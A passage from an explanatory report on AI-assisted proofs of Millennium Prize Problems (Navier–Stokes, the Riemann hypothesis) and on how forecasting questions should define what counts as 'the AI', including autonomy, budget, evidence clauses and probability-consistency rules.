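The rumours count as a human contribution even if no data leaked. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where news that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for somebody's agents to find it. A company that hears AI has solved a problem doesn't learn the method, but it does learn that spending millions on such problems may pay off. OpenAI might have tried the Millennium problems anyway to test its new model, but probably not in that week.

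### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. If it is true, it gives essentially the best possible limit on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given size.

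Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, which is 17.4 million lines long according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that, the day after the release, independent mathematicians announced they had verified it with several proof checkers. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

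#### The division of labour in Alpöge's note

The best evidence about who did what is the note Alpöge published with the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. In it, Alpöge writes that he discovered the proof "working with Claude" and that the two of them formalized it together.

Alpöge chose the direction. He had them combine two very different ideas from a toy setting, a simplified version of the problem. Then, he writes, "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting." Daniel Litt considers this kind of contribution harder than proving the lemmas.

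**Claude worked out much of the rest.** Alpöge writes that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that tens of Claude's suggestions amazed him. One example draws on an old proof by Stepanov of a version of the hypothesis for objects called function fields. That proof depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function equals zero at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a count up to a million would need a thousand lifts.

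**Another company's AI may have helped start the proof.** The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on October 6 with OpenAI's announcement of a result about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on November 16 with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement that the proof also covers. Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's. OpenAI's October 6 release was the batch of 722 AI-produced manuscripts, one of which concerned a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Häggström (2026), *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

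The unit is therefore at least Alpöge and Claude, with Lean as a tool. If the proof needed an idea from the October result, the wider unit looks a little like an ecosystem, in which one company published its system's result and a rival's employee built on it with a different system 41 days later, without anyone coordinating the two companies.

Alpöge gives credit for ideas in describing the work on the Riemann hypothesis, while OpenAI reports the number of agents, hours and tokens used on Navier–Stokes. A judge needs both kinds of information about each case to compare them. For Navier–Stokes, that would mean knowing which agent had the decisive idea and what it had been told. For the Riemann hypothesis, the judge would need the dated prompts, the number of instances and the tokens they used.

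#### Whether current AI could have done it alone

Two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected to the view of many people on social media that AI had solved the problem by itself. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points to the extensive guidance Alpöge gave over months. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who thinks Alpöge made all the right choices at the right time. Marcus concludes that, as far as he can tell, "current AI could *not* have done it on its own".

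Marcus also notes that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over many years. Biology and business have nothing comparable, so he doubts that the method will carry over to them. He argues that AGI can't have arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it.

On the other side, Alpöge himself describes Claude leaving him behind. Aaronson's title credits the models, jokingly calling them "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021. Häggström describes Alpöge's part as "judicious and patient prompting". Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had solved another Millennium problem, and Bubeck says the people overseeing them couldn't help with the mathematics.

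Marcus is right that AI didn't do it alone, and Alpöge's note supports him. But that doesn't mean AI couldn't have done it alone. Alpöge's help may only have saved Claude a long search, and a rerun without him could test this.

Marcus's point about mathlib is more about how general the achievement is than about who should get the credit. The library also supplied only part of what the work needed, since the Lean proof is more than eight times as long as mathlib, by Marcus's figure. But Lean does help explain why mathematics suits large numbers of agents so well, as in the Fermat project.

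#### Anthropic's attempt in August

Three months before the proof, Anthropic ran something close to a test without the expert. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, which tested their ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

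Claude improved a related result but didn't prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2% by combining several published lines of work. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote at the time that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

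At first sight this supports Marcus, because Claude failed with encouragement alone and succeeded with Alpöge. But several other things changed between August and November:

- *The model.* Anthropic used a research version of Claude in August, and a company can improve a model considerably in three months.
- *The literature.* OpenAI published its October results only after the August attempt.
- *The budget.* The August run used 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the price Willison used for Astra. OpenAI's agents used about 4,200 times as many on Navier–Stokes.
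- *The number of tries.* Sumner's two sessions are far too few to show that something is impossible.

The budget alone could explain the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a run like Sumner's had one chance in a thousand of proving the hypothesis. One run would almost certainly fail, but 4,200 independent runs, for the price of the Navier–Stokes effort, would have a 98.5% chance of at least one success, and Lean could identify the correct proof. Real runs tend to fail in similar ways, so the true figure might be much lower, or even zero if the model could never find the key idea without Alpöge.

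The August run is better evidence for a smaller claim, that Claude could already find a significant new result in this field when the person prompting it supplied no mathematics. But Claude was sceptical at first that it could make progress, and Anthropic thinks Sumner's encouraging messages helped it get past this. The August result would not meet a milestone that required an AI to work without any human messages.

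### Verdicts under real forecasting questions

Forecasters had been betting on the Millennium problems for years, under wordings that treat human help very differently.

#### "Solved by AI"

The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) has the shortest wording. Before either proof, 230 forecasters together gave Yes a 38% chance.

"Next" limits the question to one problem. Navier–Stokes came first, so the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count, however much of it Claude did. Going by the headline, the answer for Navier–Stokes is Yes, because agents produced the argument and its wording doesn't exclude agents managed by people. A forecaster who predicted No could cite the European Mathematical Society, which also credits mathematicians. But "by AI" can hardly mean that no mathematician was involved, because that would exclude every system that learned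 from mathematicians' papers. As with any Metaculus question, a narrower definition in the resolution criteria would override this reading.

The order could change if "solved" means accepted by the Clay Institute. According to TVP World, the institute's rules require an approved outlet to publish the solution, which must then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. If the institute recognised the Riemann proof first, the question would depend on a result that its author describes as joint work, and administrators might have to annul the question.

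#### "Operating independently"

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets two further conditions. The AI system must operate independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish its proof or disproof. (To determine a problem's undecidability is to show that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it.)

Ten thousand agents under one operator can count as "an AI system", so the obstacle is the independence condition. Staff redirected the agents, gave them the Euler proof and combined their ideas during the run, and Quanta describes the agents as autonomous but "under their direction". The question's wording is "operating", and the operation depended on people, so the verdict for Navier–Stokes should be No. Someone could still argue that the agents were independent in their mathematics, which was probably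 what the question's author cared about. The case for No is stronger for the Riemann hypothesis, where a person also guided the mathematics.

The publication condition is about evidence, and it can delay the milestone's date by years without any change in what AI has done. The condition may also be hard to meet for the Riemann proof until someone finds a shorter argument, since no referee can read 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof massively, but a simplified version written by people might no longer count as the AI system's proof.

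#### "No new mathematical insights"

Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* has the most detailed rules, and Manifold's 2035 version of the question uses the same ones. Before either proof, bettors put the chance of Yes at 31% for the 2030 question and 50% for the 2035 one.

A peer-reviewed paper or an accepted submission to the Clay Institute must show that an AI system generated the proof and that the proof fully resolves the problem. People may design, train, fine-tune or prompt the model, but the AI must produce the complete argument autonomously. Another sentence limits human assistance to setting up the architecture, curating publicly available training data and checking formatting, and bars people from adding "new mathematical insights".

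Alpöge's contribution fails this test because he steered the work towards a combination of ideas and then towards the right setting for them. That is mathematical insight, even if Claude supplied some of the ideas.

The Navier–Stokes proof probably passes. In its account, OpenAI credits no part of the argument to its staff, and the Euler equations were a well-known stepping stone, so the decision to use them wasn't a new insight. The strategy that Córdoba and his colleagues had suggested doesn't count as new either, because they suggested it before the agents started.

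Two details could still turn it into a No. The list of permitted human assistance doesn't include moving agents between problems or combining their results, so a strict judge could answer No on that basis. But the list can't be complete, because it also omits prompting, which the sentence before it allows. The limit to *publicly available* training data could matter more. If evidence emerged that Buckmaster and Alpöge's private drafts had helped to train OpenAI's model, and the drafts contained an idea the proof uses, the judge should settle on No.

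Bettors on the 2035 market had argued in advance about human help. One asked what would happen if AI clearly played a major role but the prize went to a person who used it. The reply was that a person "cannot provide any part of the solution", which is stricter than the written rule about new insights. Another bettor thought the market should be at 5% or less, because AI and people together would surely solve a problem before AI alone did. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts as the work of AI alone, then AI alone solved one first.

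The introduction to the 2030 and 2035 markets also mentions "a single AI system", while the nearly identical text of Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* says "an AI system". The difference could matter to someone who thinks that agents running two successive versions of a model aren't a single system. But the criteria of the 2030 and 2035 markets say "an AI system", so a judge should use that wording.

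#### The verdicts

| Wording | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| "One model solved it" | No: thousands of copies and more than one model | No: Claude and a mathematician |
| "The next Millennium Prize Problem", "solved by AI" (Metaculus) | Yes, on the headline | Not the next one, unless the Clay Institute's acceptance decides the order |
| "An AI system, operating independently", with journal publication (Metaculus) | No: staff steered the run | No: Alpöge guided the mathematics |
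| An AI system, with no new human insights and peer-reviewed evidence (Manifold) | Probably yes on autonomy, once a qualifying paper appears | No |
| "People and AI solved it together" | Yes, if managing the agents counts | Yes |

An older Manifold market asked instead whether an AI system would be *credited* with solving one of the problems by the end of June 2025, and Manifold settled it as No. Its criteria called for at least two reputable papers. This rule lets whoever writes about the result decide what counts as the AI, and for Navier–Stokes, Quanta's title and the European Mathematical Society's statement would support different answers.

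The conditions on independence and publication also affected the forecasts. Late in 2025 or soon afterwards, Metaculus forecasters expected somebody, human or AI, to solve the next Millennium problem by September 2031. They expected an independent AI system to solve one and publish the solution in a journal by June 2035, almost four years later. The two groups were small (61 and 20 people) and different, so the wording doesn't account for the whole gap. Mowshowitz notes that in July 2026 Metaculus still projected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s.

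Manifold's remaining uncertainty is about evidence. A referee can check whether a proof is correct but usually can't check where it came from, and neither can Lean. A paper on Navier–Stokes would have to include the prompts and the agents' logs to "demonstrate" that an AI system generated the proof. The rules of the 2030 market also require a qualifying proof to be publicly available before January 1, 2030, but it's unclear whether the peer-reviewed paper must appear by then too. OpenAI's proof has been public since September 2026, so if a journal accepts it in February 2030, bettors on both sides will have a reasonable case.

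## Writing a forecast question that fixes the unit

Manifold's 2035 market on the Millennium problems has changed its rules. An early version required the AI to work "without any human assistance during the solution process". A later version lets people prompt the model and bars them only from adding new mathematical insights. The Navier–Stokes proof would fail the early rule, because OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems during the run, but it probably passes the later one. Someone who bet on No under the early rule could therefore lose because the rules changed.

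Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question after it opens, because changes can affect forecasts people already submitted. The writer therefore has to decide what counts as the AI before anyone knows which system will reach the milestone. This is hard to get right. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, even though volunteers review them before they open.

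### Six clauses and how they fail

The example question below has a clause for each choice that affects the unit. It uses an invented milestone, AI that can check the plans of new houses against the building rules.

> **Will an AI product check house plans without human help before January 1, 2030?** The product must be one version, released or not, which the testers use through one account without changing its settings. It may contain any number of models, run as any number of copies, and use any software and tools except web search. The developer must hand over the finished product before the testers choose the plans. A national building authority tests the product on 100 unpublished sets of plans, then publishes the reports, costs and logs. The product must return one report per house, and running it, including failed attempts, may cost at most €400 per house in 2026 euros. Between the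 first set of plans and the last report, people may restart a failed computer but may not help in any other way. In at least 90 sets, the product must find every breach of the rules and raise no more than one false alarm per set. The platform's administrators decide the answer from the authority's published results. Three building inspectors, whom the platform names before forecasting starts, settle disputes about what counts as a breach. The answer is Yes if a product passes before the deadline, No if authorities have tested at least five products and none has passed, and N/A otherwise.

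The last sentence follows the practice in *How to write forecasting questions*, whose author has made nearly 200 markets and states the conditions for Yes, No and N/A separately. Writing out the No condition reveals a gap here, because if nobody ever ran the test, a No would show only that nobody was interested.

Writers defining the unit most often leave the number of AIs open, since "an AI system" can mean one product or ten thousand agents. A writer who wants the widest unit can use the word "collectively", as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of AI researchers, does in a definition based on what machines can do. Writers can also narrow the unit by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AGI to be a "commercially available AI system", so the internal model that solved Navier–Stokes couldn't qualify until OpenAI sold it, whatever its abilities.

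A **harness** clause can depend on a term that nobody knows how to apply. *Best practices for question writing* lists "hardcoded knowledge" beside "AGI" as a term with too many meanings, and one of its examples is a question about when an AI "using no hardcoded knowledge" will be superhuman at the video game Angry Birds. A judge can much more easily check when a developer finished a harness than how much knowledge it contains. The question was also flawed because few people seemed interested in the yearly Angry Birds competition, so the answer depended mainly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try.

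A **budget** clause makes a question about house inspection informative if its limit is near an inspector's fee. A cap of €2 million per house would have no effect, and a cap of one cent would decide the answer by itself. The writer also has to specify what the limit covers. The Forecasting Research Institute caps "inference cost", the cost of running the model, which leaves out the wages of the engineers who build the harness. For questions that run ten years or more, Metaculus generally prefers amounts that allow for inflation.

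The usual fault in an **autonomy** clause is a single undefined word, such as "independently". Metaculus recommends a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant who saw the future could say definitively whether the criteria had come true. A clairvoyant who had read every message in the Navier–Stokes run still couldn't say whether the agents operated "independently", but could say whether a person had sent them instructions. The clause should also state that its list of permitted help is complete. On Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, a trader had to ask whether a person's solution with significant AI assistance would count.

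An **evidence** clause fails when the source it names never reports. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions that AI agents had written. Three had to be annulled because data were unavailable, and for two of those, the named sources didn't publish such data at all. The Manifold market for 2035 has a similar flaw. One of its two accepted forms of evidence is an "officially accepted CMI submission", but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* state that the institute doesn't accept direct submissions. Metaculus advises writers to name a fallback source. The model question allows any national building authority to run the test, so it doesn't depend on one office.

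If a question resolves on people's opinions, forecasters end up predicting those opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the experts' median of 2050 estimates when that majority will agree. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* also depends on opinion, because it requires that the AI be "credited as the principal solver". Metaculus' checklist warns against such criteria because public figures under pressure choose vague words.

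Metaculus also reserves the final decision for its administrators. Its question on weakly general AI, which gives the author a vote, would break that rule today. The platform normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle. Bosse and colleagues' expert averaged 13 minutes per question about ordinary news. Nobody can read the logs of 10,000 agents in 15 minutes, so outside experts have to read them and publish a short finding for the administrator to use.

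### The ordering rule

Some questions differ only in what counts as the AI. Suppose that everything that counts as unit A also counts as unit B, and let T be the date on which a unit first reaches the milestone. Then

T_B ≤ T_A

and so, for every date t,

P(T_B ≤ t) ≥ P(T_A ≤ t).

In the house-plan example, suppose an architect and an AI product together first meet the standard on May 4, 2028. Three agents from different companies meet it without people on February 10, 2029, and a single product meets it alone on November 21, 2030. A question that allows human help would settle on the 2028 date, one about any AI systems without people on the 2029 date, and one about a unified system on the 2030 date. If the single product had met the standard first, on January 15, 2028, all three questions would have settled on that date, because a single product counts under each of them.

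A forecaster can use the rule to check answers long before any of this happens.

| Reached by the end of | AI, with or without people | AI systems without people | One unified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| 2029 | 70% | 45% | 50% |
| 2031 | 85% | 70% | 60% |

The row for 2029 contains a mistake, since success by one unified system can't be more likely than success by any AI systems at all. If the forecaster traded at these prices, someone could buy a €1 bet on the AI systems for 45 cents, sell one on the unified system for 50 cents, and be sure to keep the 5-cent difference. If both milestones arrived, the two payouts would cancel, and if only the AI systems succeeded, the trader would gain another euro.

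*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used guaranteed profits like this to measure how much AI forecasters contradict themselves. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, but automatically adjusting a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions didn't improve its accuracy. A forecaster who finds a mistake like the one for 2029 should therefore reconsider both numbers instead of just averaging them.

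The words "with or without people" in the table are essential because they let the question resolve when AI reaches the milestone alone. A question that required people to contribute could stay open even after that happened.

Real forecasts break the rule too. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and some respondents may think an occupation is more than its tasks.

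### The bundle rule

Some milestones consist of several criteria that one system must meet. If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates on which *any* system first meets each criterion, then

T_unified ≥ max(T₁, …, Tₙ).

Suppose that an AI architect's assistant has to do four jobs, and that a different product is the first to do each:

- check plans (March 2027);
- estimate building costs (August 2027);
- write a planning application (January 2028);
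- answer neighbours' objections at a public hearing (June 2029).

No single product can have done all four before June 2029. If the first one to do so arrives in February 2031, requiring one system adds a 20-month delay.

The same rule limits probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives the four jobs chances of 95%, 90%, 85% and 40% of being done by the end of 2029. The chance of a unified system by then can be at most 40%, so a forecast of 50% would be a mistake.

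If the question lets a different product do each job, the probability also has a lower limit. For two events with probabilities p and q, Paleka and colleagues' check requires the chance of both to be at least p + q − 1. For four events, the limit is the sum of their probabilities minus 3, which here gives 10%. The forecaster's answer should therefore be between 10% and 40%, and it would be 29% if the four events were independent. For a unified system, the probability could be as low as zero, because separate products could do all four jobs for decades before anyone combined them.

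The rule assumes that the separate tests were no harder than those in the bundle. If the first product to estimate costs had to do it for €10 a house and the bundle allows €400, a unified system could pass earlier than the separate dates suggest.

### Ladders of questions

A ladder is a set of questions that are identical except for the unit. Its usual rungs are "AI, with or without people", "AI systems without people" and "one unified system without people". Because each rung includes the next, the differences between their probabilities have a direct meaning. Suppose the forecaster changes the 2029 row to 70%, 50% and 40%:

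- There is a 20% chance that by then AI will have done it only with people's help.
- There is a 10% chance that several systems will have done it without people, but no unified system will have.
- There is a 30% chance that nobody will have done it with AI at all.

If AI systems succeed without people by 2029, the chance that a unified system has also succeeded is 40/50, or 80%. This forecaster thinks doing without people is harder than combining the systems. Median dates are less useful here, because the difference between two medians may not equal the median wait.

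The rungs must have the same deadline, evidence and judges, and the same people should forecast all of them. The writer should copy the full criteria into each question. Metaculus's checklist advises against criteria that refer to another question, because readers then miss details. The first rung also needs a minimum AI contribution. Otherwise, a person's proof would count even if they had only used a chatbot to correct the spelling.

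#### Real questions that come close

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 26.8% chance that an AI system operating independently would solve one and have the proof published in a journal before 2030. An AI that solves a problem independently also satisfies LEAP's wording, so LEAP's probability for 2030 should be at least as high, but it was about 7 points lower.

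The evidence clauses probably explain much of this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, at least two years after publication. So a proof published in a journal in mid-2029 could count on Metaculus but not in LEAP's forecast for 2030. The forecasters also differed, with 277 experts on LEAP and 18 people on Metaculus.

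LEAP's forecasters also disagreed about the unit. LEAP's definition of "substantially assist" required that five mathematicians would agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Forecasters who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful speed-up of joint work, while those who gave low ones read the phrase more narrowly. Mayland warns that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

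AI has since solved two of the problems, but LEAP's question for 2027 should still settle as No, because the two-year wait for Navier–Stokes can't end before September 2028. The Riemann proof may take longer. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute won't accept a computer check alone and that mathematicians must also understand the proof.

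In another pair of questions, the broader one at least has the higher forecast. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which doesn't limit who solves it, stood at 58%. The Metaculus question about an AI operating independently stood at 39.3% for a date two years later. A later deadline can't lower the chance that someone solves a problem, so the gap at the later date is at least 18.7 points. But the broader question had already closed, so its forecasts may have been older, and only 14 people had answered the narrower one. Part of the gap also comes from the journal requirement.

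Surveys have the same problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives two definitions of machine intelligence. In one, machines are "collectively able" to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. In the other, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The share of tasks, the human standard and the cost requirement all change along with the unit, so a reader couldn't attribute a gap between the two forecasts to the word "collectively".

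### Strict and loose wording

People may be unable to show that anyone has met a question's strict criteria. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes the write-up, paper and Lean proof that OpenAI published, but these don't let outsiders trace what people told the agents. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will reach a milestone without help by 2030, and a 30% chance that the company responsible will publish its logs. If the two are independent, a question that requires logs has an 18% chance of Yes. Most of the uncertainty is then about whether the company will publish, and a reader who took the 18% as a forecast of AI progress would greatly underestimate the chance of the milestone.

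Loose criteria lead to disputes. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and they needed an arbiter. According to *types of specification problems in forecasting*, the arbiter was still unsure about the decision afterwards.

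The same post makes the best case for leaving a question somewhat loose. When a writer can't foresee how the wording might fail to match the intention, a trusted arbiter can follow the intention. *Systematizing epistemics* describes this as a choice between writing the details in advance and stating principles with a procedure for deciding details later. For AI milestones, details written in advance go out of date quickly. A writer in 2020 could hardly have known to specify whether staff may move agents from one famous problem to another.

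A sensible compromise is to set strict limits on what people may do but accept more than one kind of proof. The question can accept full logs or a report from an outside body that has read them, but it should not accept a company's word alone, particularly if a lot of money is at stake. In a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he deleted tweets. He did, and more than one person made over $10,000. A laboratory could change the outcome of a loosely worded question for less money by describing its system as autonomous in a press release.

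### A real question, rewritten

The Metaculus question about when an AI system, "operating independently", will solve a Millennium problem leaves open how many copies or models that system may contain. The word "independently" fails the clairvoyant test, and the question's journal requirement can delay the answer by years. Since Metaculus discourages changes to open questions, the version below would be a new question about the four problems still unsolved.

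> **When will AI systems solve one of the four remaining Millennium Prize Problems without human help during the run?** The *problems* are the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture, P versus NP, and Yang–Mills existence and mass gap, in the Clay Institute's official wording on January 1, 2027. A proof, a disproof or a proof of undecidability counts. A problem stops counting once someone has published a correct solution that doesn't meet the conditions of this question. The *unit* is any number of AI systems, released or not, with one owner or several. The *harness* may include any software and tools, including web search, which the systems may change during the run but people may not. There is no limit on *copies or budget*. The conditions for *autonomy* apply to the run, which starts when the first system receives the problem and ends when the proof is complete. During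 the run, people may pay for more computing and restart failed computers, but they may not do anything else that affects it, such as sending messages, switching models, moving copies between problems or combining drafts. Before the run, they may choose the problem and write instructions that contain only published mathematics. The *evidence* for the mathematics must be a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, or a Lean proof without gaps that uses only Lean's standard axioms and whose statement the Resolution Council accepts as equivalent to the official one. The evidence for autonomy must be the complete logs, or a report by an outside body that has read them. Both must appear within two years of the proof. The *Resolution Council* is three mathematicians, whom Metaculus names with two replacements before forecasting starts, and it decides by majority. Where these conditions don't cover a case,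 the council follows the purpose of the question, which is to find out when AI can solve such a problem with nobody steering it. The *answer* is the date on which the proof became public, even if the evidence appears later. If no solution qualifies before January 1, 2070, or if all four problems stop counting, the answer is "after January 1, 2070".

The evidence clause can be met in two ways because computer checking isn't yet possible for every problem. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of the official statements in Lean, marks the Hodge and Yang–Mills statements as incomplete, so a Lean proof of either couldn't yet show that the official problem was solved.

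The last line covers the case where people, with or without AI, solve all four problems first. Annulling the question then would be a mistake, because it would cancel the scores of the forecasters who had expected human help to matter.

To make a ladder, the writer would copy the question twice and change one clause in each copy. The autonomy clause in the easier question would let people help in any way, provided that AI supplied an essential part of the proof. The unit clause in the harder question would require one version of one product. If these questions had covered all six problems from the start of 2026, the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs would both have counted only in the easier question.
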